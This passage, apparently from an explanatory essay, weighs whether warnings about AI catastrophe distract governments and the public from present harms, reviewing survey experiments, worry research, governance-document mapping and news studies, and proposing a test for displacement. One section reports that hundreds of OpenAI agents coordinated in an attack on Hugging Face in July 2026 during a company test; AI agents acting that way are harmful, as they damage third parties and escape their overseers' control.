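| Both AI risks gain | 20 | 18 | 62 | −0.3 |

Total time is fixed in all three cases, so a shortage of time alone doesn't prove the critics right. In the last row, present harms gain three hours, but their share of the committee's AI time falls from 60 to 47 per cent. Whether that counts as distraction depends on whether attention is measured in hours or as a share of AI time.

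### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

The best-known test of the distraction claim measured public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

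In each experiment, three groups each saw five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI destroying humanity, another's were about its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

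The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all of them were false, about three would still pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
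|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which was not quite significant after the correction and did not appear again in the larger Study 3. In Study 1, the extinction headlines also increased concern about immediate harms, as the complements view predicts. Participants in Study 3 thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

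These are good experiments, but they test a narrower question than whether overseers who attend to one AI risk attend less to others. A participant can rate both extinction and job losses ten out of ten, while a committee chair who spends a morning on one subject has less time for the rest. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank outcomes, which is closer to what a chair does, but their main results concern the ratings. The participants had also read a few headlines once, whereas legislators hear from lobbyists and constituents for months.

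In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly concludes that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect in individuals but do not show how institutions set agendas, spend money and direct regulators.

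### What governments did in 2023

The surge of extinction warnings in spring 2023 provides a rough test of the distraction claim in government. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference, among other subjects. The AI Safety Summit in Britain that November fits the claim better, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. The organisers explained that other international and national processes were better places to deal with bias and misinformation.

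Funding for work on present harms did not stop either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" also rose after the spring.

This rules out a collapse of interest in present harms during 2023, but not a smaller loss. ChatGPT had increased interest in almost everything about AI, so present harms might have received even more attention without the warnings. Foundations also plan grants months ahead, so a change in their priorities would not yet appear in the 2023 figures.

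### Worry and attention

Research on other dangers suggests that people can keep worrying about a problem after they stop paying attention to it. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis is that people have limited emotional resources, so worrying more about one threat means worrying less about others. The related "finite pool of attention" hypothesis is that noticing and discussing one threat more means noticing and discussing others less.

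Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, used the sudden arrival of COVID-19 to test both hypotheses in the United States, Italy and China. They asked people how much they worried about various threats and how much attention they paid to them, and tracked those threats on Twitter and in the news. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. A large survey that followed Americans over time confirmed the result. An earlier version of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), found the same pattern for terrorism.

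British evidence points the same way. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little sign that the pandemic had reduced concern about climate change, which respondents rated a bigger threat than COVID-19. But according to The Psychologist, the same team examined about 124 million British tweets and found that tweets about climate change had declined. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* also reports that the subject became less publicly prominent during the pandemic.

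Some psychologists instead expect worry about one danger to spread to others, which they call affect generalisation. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* presents this as a rival prediction to the finite pool of worry and describes earlier evidence as mixed. Sisco and colleagues found that worry about COVID-19 and worry about climate change tended to rise together. People's belief that the two problems were related did not fully explain this.

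If AI follows the same pattern, Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, which is the thing least likely to change. Voters could remain just as worried about biased hiring software while newspapers and committees spent less time on it. But the comparison is far from exact, because a pandemic that closes schools and offices is a much bigger shock than anything AI has yet caused. Two AI risks also have more in common than a virus and the climate do, so one hearing can more easily cover both.

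### Which risks official texts cover

Tweets are only indirect evidence of what governments do. The largest source on government action is a project that maps AI laws, standards and policy documents by the risks they discuss. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) launched it as a pilot in October 2025. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that catalogues AI risks, runs the project with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose AGORA archive supplies the documents.

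According to CSET, the team first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used the chosen model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify more than 950 documents. The current version covers over 1,000 documents from the archive, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative copied on 23 March 2026. The model scores each document from 1 to 3 on each of the 24 risk categories that Saeri and colleagues also used. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* explains that good coverage requires clear and specific references to a risk and at least several sentences describing it.

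| Among the most covered | Among the least covered |
|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure (unreliable, see below) | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human work |
| Loss of privacy | Centralisation of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

Multi-agent risks are harms that arise when many AI systems interact. AI welfare concerns harm to the systems themselves, if they can be harmed.

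The lists don't divide neatly into catastrophic and present risks. Privacy and environmental damage are both present harms, but privacy gets much more coverage. The best-covered subjects seem to be mostly those that regulators already knew how to handle. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* first took the pattern of coverage as a sign that legislators were willing to devote attention to model safety. A later version suggests instead that some topics are more mature, have technical or legal frameworks available, or fit existing regulatory concepts better.

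The method has serious limits. Most of the documents come from the US federal government and many are only proposals, so the lists are little guide to priorities in the EU or China. The language model tends to find coverage wherever a document uses governance vocabulary. According to the earlier page, the model also did not interpret "governance failure" well enough for that category's high rank to be reliable, although the later lists still include it. The tool was tried on only six documents before it was used on a thousand, and a systematic check of its accuracy was still under way in 2026.

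A policy can also cover a risk without requiring anyone to act. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scores policies against a list of risks. Only 2 per cent of the policy-risk combinations get the top score, which is for provisions with enforcement, and nearly all of those come from the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act.

### State reports, African policy and the news

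Smaller studies, in which people read the documents, provide a partial check. Most of the US state committee reports that Migineishvili and colleagues examined date from years when extinction warnings were prominent, yet they gave catastrophic risks little or no space, so the warnings do not seem to have taken up much of these committees' attention. The reports often covered risks in general only briefly. In state capitals, AI risks may have competed for attention mainly with enthusiasm about AI's benefits.

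African governments show a similar preference. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches and public statements from 2023 to 2026, along with AI strategies from thirteen countries and the African Union. All fourteen strategies put high emphasis on development, while six put low emphasis on safety. When governments discussed risks, they focused on near-term ones such as disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms and lost jobs. They gave little attention to the concentration of power, dependence on foreign technology or the dangers of more capable models.

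One explanation is that governments short of electricity and doctors treat AI safety as a luxury. Iluobe and Selvan partly accept this, but reply that some of the harm has already happened. During Kenya's 2022 election, for example, altered audio clips and automated accounts inflamed ethnic tensions. The result also depends on which documents a study uses. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety but its speeches scored low, so a study that used only one kind of document would have misjudged the government.

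Extinction has not dominated news coverage either. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to pick out negative effects of AI in English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks came fifth of six categories, behind risks to society, legal rights, content safety and people's thinking, and ahead of environmental risks.

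*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covered six of the countries using MIT's risk categories, and found that "socioeconomic and environmental" risks got the most coverage. Environmental harm is therefore in the top category in this study but came last in the other, though the same team drew both samples from the same period. A risk's rank depends heavily on which other risks are grouped with it. Coverage also varied with outlets' politics. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harm. Both studies could use only articles outside paywalls, and their totals span almost three years, which could hide a few weeks in which one risk crowded out the rest.

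### Multi-agent risk and the July attack

Multi-agent risk was among the least covered subjects in both the October 2025 pilot and the March 2026 version of the map. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in attacking Hugging Face. The attack shows that a risk with little official coverage can lead to a serious incident within four months. A legislature that relied on the map to plan its preparations would have put coordinated agents near the bottom of its priorities.

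The case can't show that other risks had taken attention from multi-agent risk, because few companies ran large groups of agents before 2026 and governments had little reason to write about them earlier. It also doesn't show that more documents would have prevented the attack, which came out of a private company's test. The attack was partly a security problem, and security is the most covered category, so some officials may have been working on the problem under that name. Multi-agent risk is also easy to pick out in hindsight because the attack drew attention to it, while no comparable incident did so for the other subjects at the bottom of the list.

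### Why low coverage is not enough

A risk may have little coverage because nobody has thought about it, because it is small or new, or because another body already deals with it. AGORA includes only documents that directly and substantively address AI, so a general law on power station emissions would not count, even if it limited the pollution from data centres. Some oversight also leaves no public document.

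A risk is neglected if it gets too little attention for its size, so proving neglect requires an estimate of that size. The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues could provide one, but it doesn't distinguish very well between risks. According to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risk categories more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe on current trends. By that standard, whichever risks governments prioritised least would probably look neglected.

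A single year's count of documents cannot show whether attention to one AI risk has displaced attention to another, because that requires a comparison over time. Suppose an archive gained 90 documents on cyberattacks and 10 on job losses in the past year. If it gained 10 on each the year before, work on cyberattacks grew without reducing work on job losses. If it instead gained 10 on cyberattacks and 50 on job losses the year before, work on cyberattacks may have displaced work on job losses.

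Sullivan's study of US airline safety followed one agency over time and found some displacement between rules about people and rules about aircraft. No comparable study of AI oversight appears to exist. Ministers announced the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 decision to stop working on bias as a change of priorities, so although it looks like displacement, it may have had little to do with a shortage of staff time.

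### A test for displacement

A proper test would compare how one body used its time before and after a sudden event involving one risk. The July attack would be a suitable event for studying a Senate committee because the committee did not cause it or choose its date. Researchers could classify each minute of the public hearing transcripts by subject and use staff diaries to track work outside the hearings. They should decide how to count minutes that concern two risks before they see the results.

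They would also have to estimate what the committee would have done without the attack, since elections and recesses also change its calendar. They could compare the same months of 2024, which was also an election year, though AI agents were a much smaller subject then. They could also look at a committee that does not deal with AI agents to see how much the 2026 election reduced committees' hours in general.

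Suppose these comparisons suggest that, without the attack, the committee would have spent 12 hours on AI agents and 18 on children's safety online. It actually spends 30 on agents and 12 on children's safety. Agents gained 18 hours and children's safety lost 6, so *d* is 6/18, or about 0.33. The other 12 hours came from business unrelated to either risk. If the committee gives children's safety six extra hours the following spring, the attack only postponed that work.

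Studying one committee would not settle whether attention to one risk displaces attention to another, because its chair might simply prefer one subject. Displacement should be greatest on the floor of a chamber, which takes one bill at a time, smaller among committees that work in parallel, and smaller still in an agency that can hire. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of the attack from that of the employees' public warnings in September. This may be impossible for Congress but easier for a regulator that reacted in August.

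Researchers could run the same test in the other direction after a scandal about a present harm, such as a chatbot that encouraged a child to self-harm. If hours spent on loss of control fell by as much as hours spent on present harms do after a cyberattack, the cause would be limited time rather than anything specific to talk of catastrophe.
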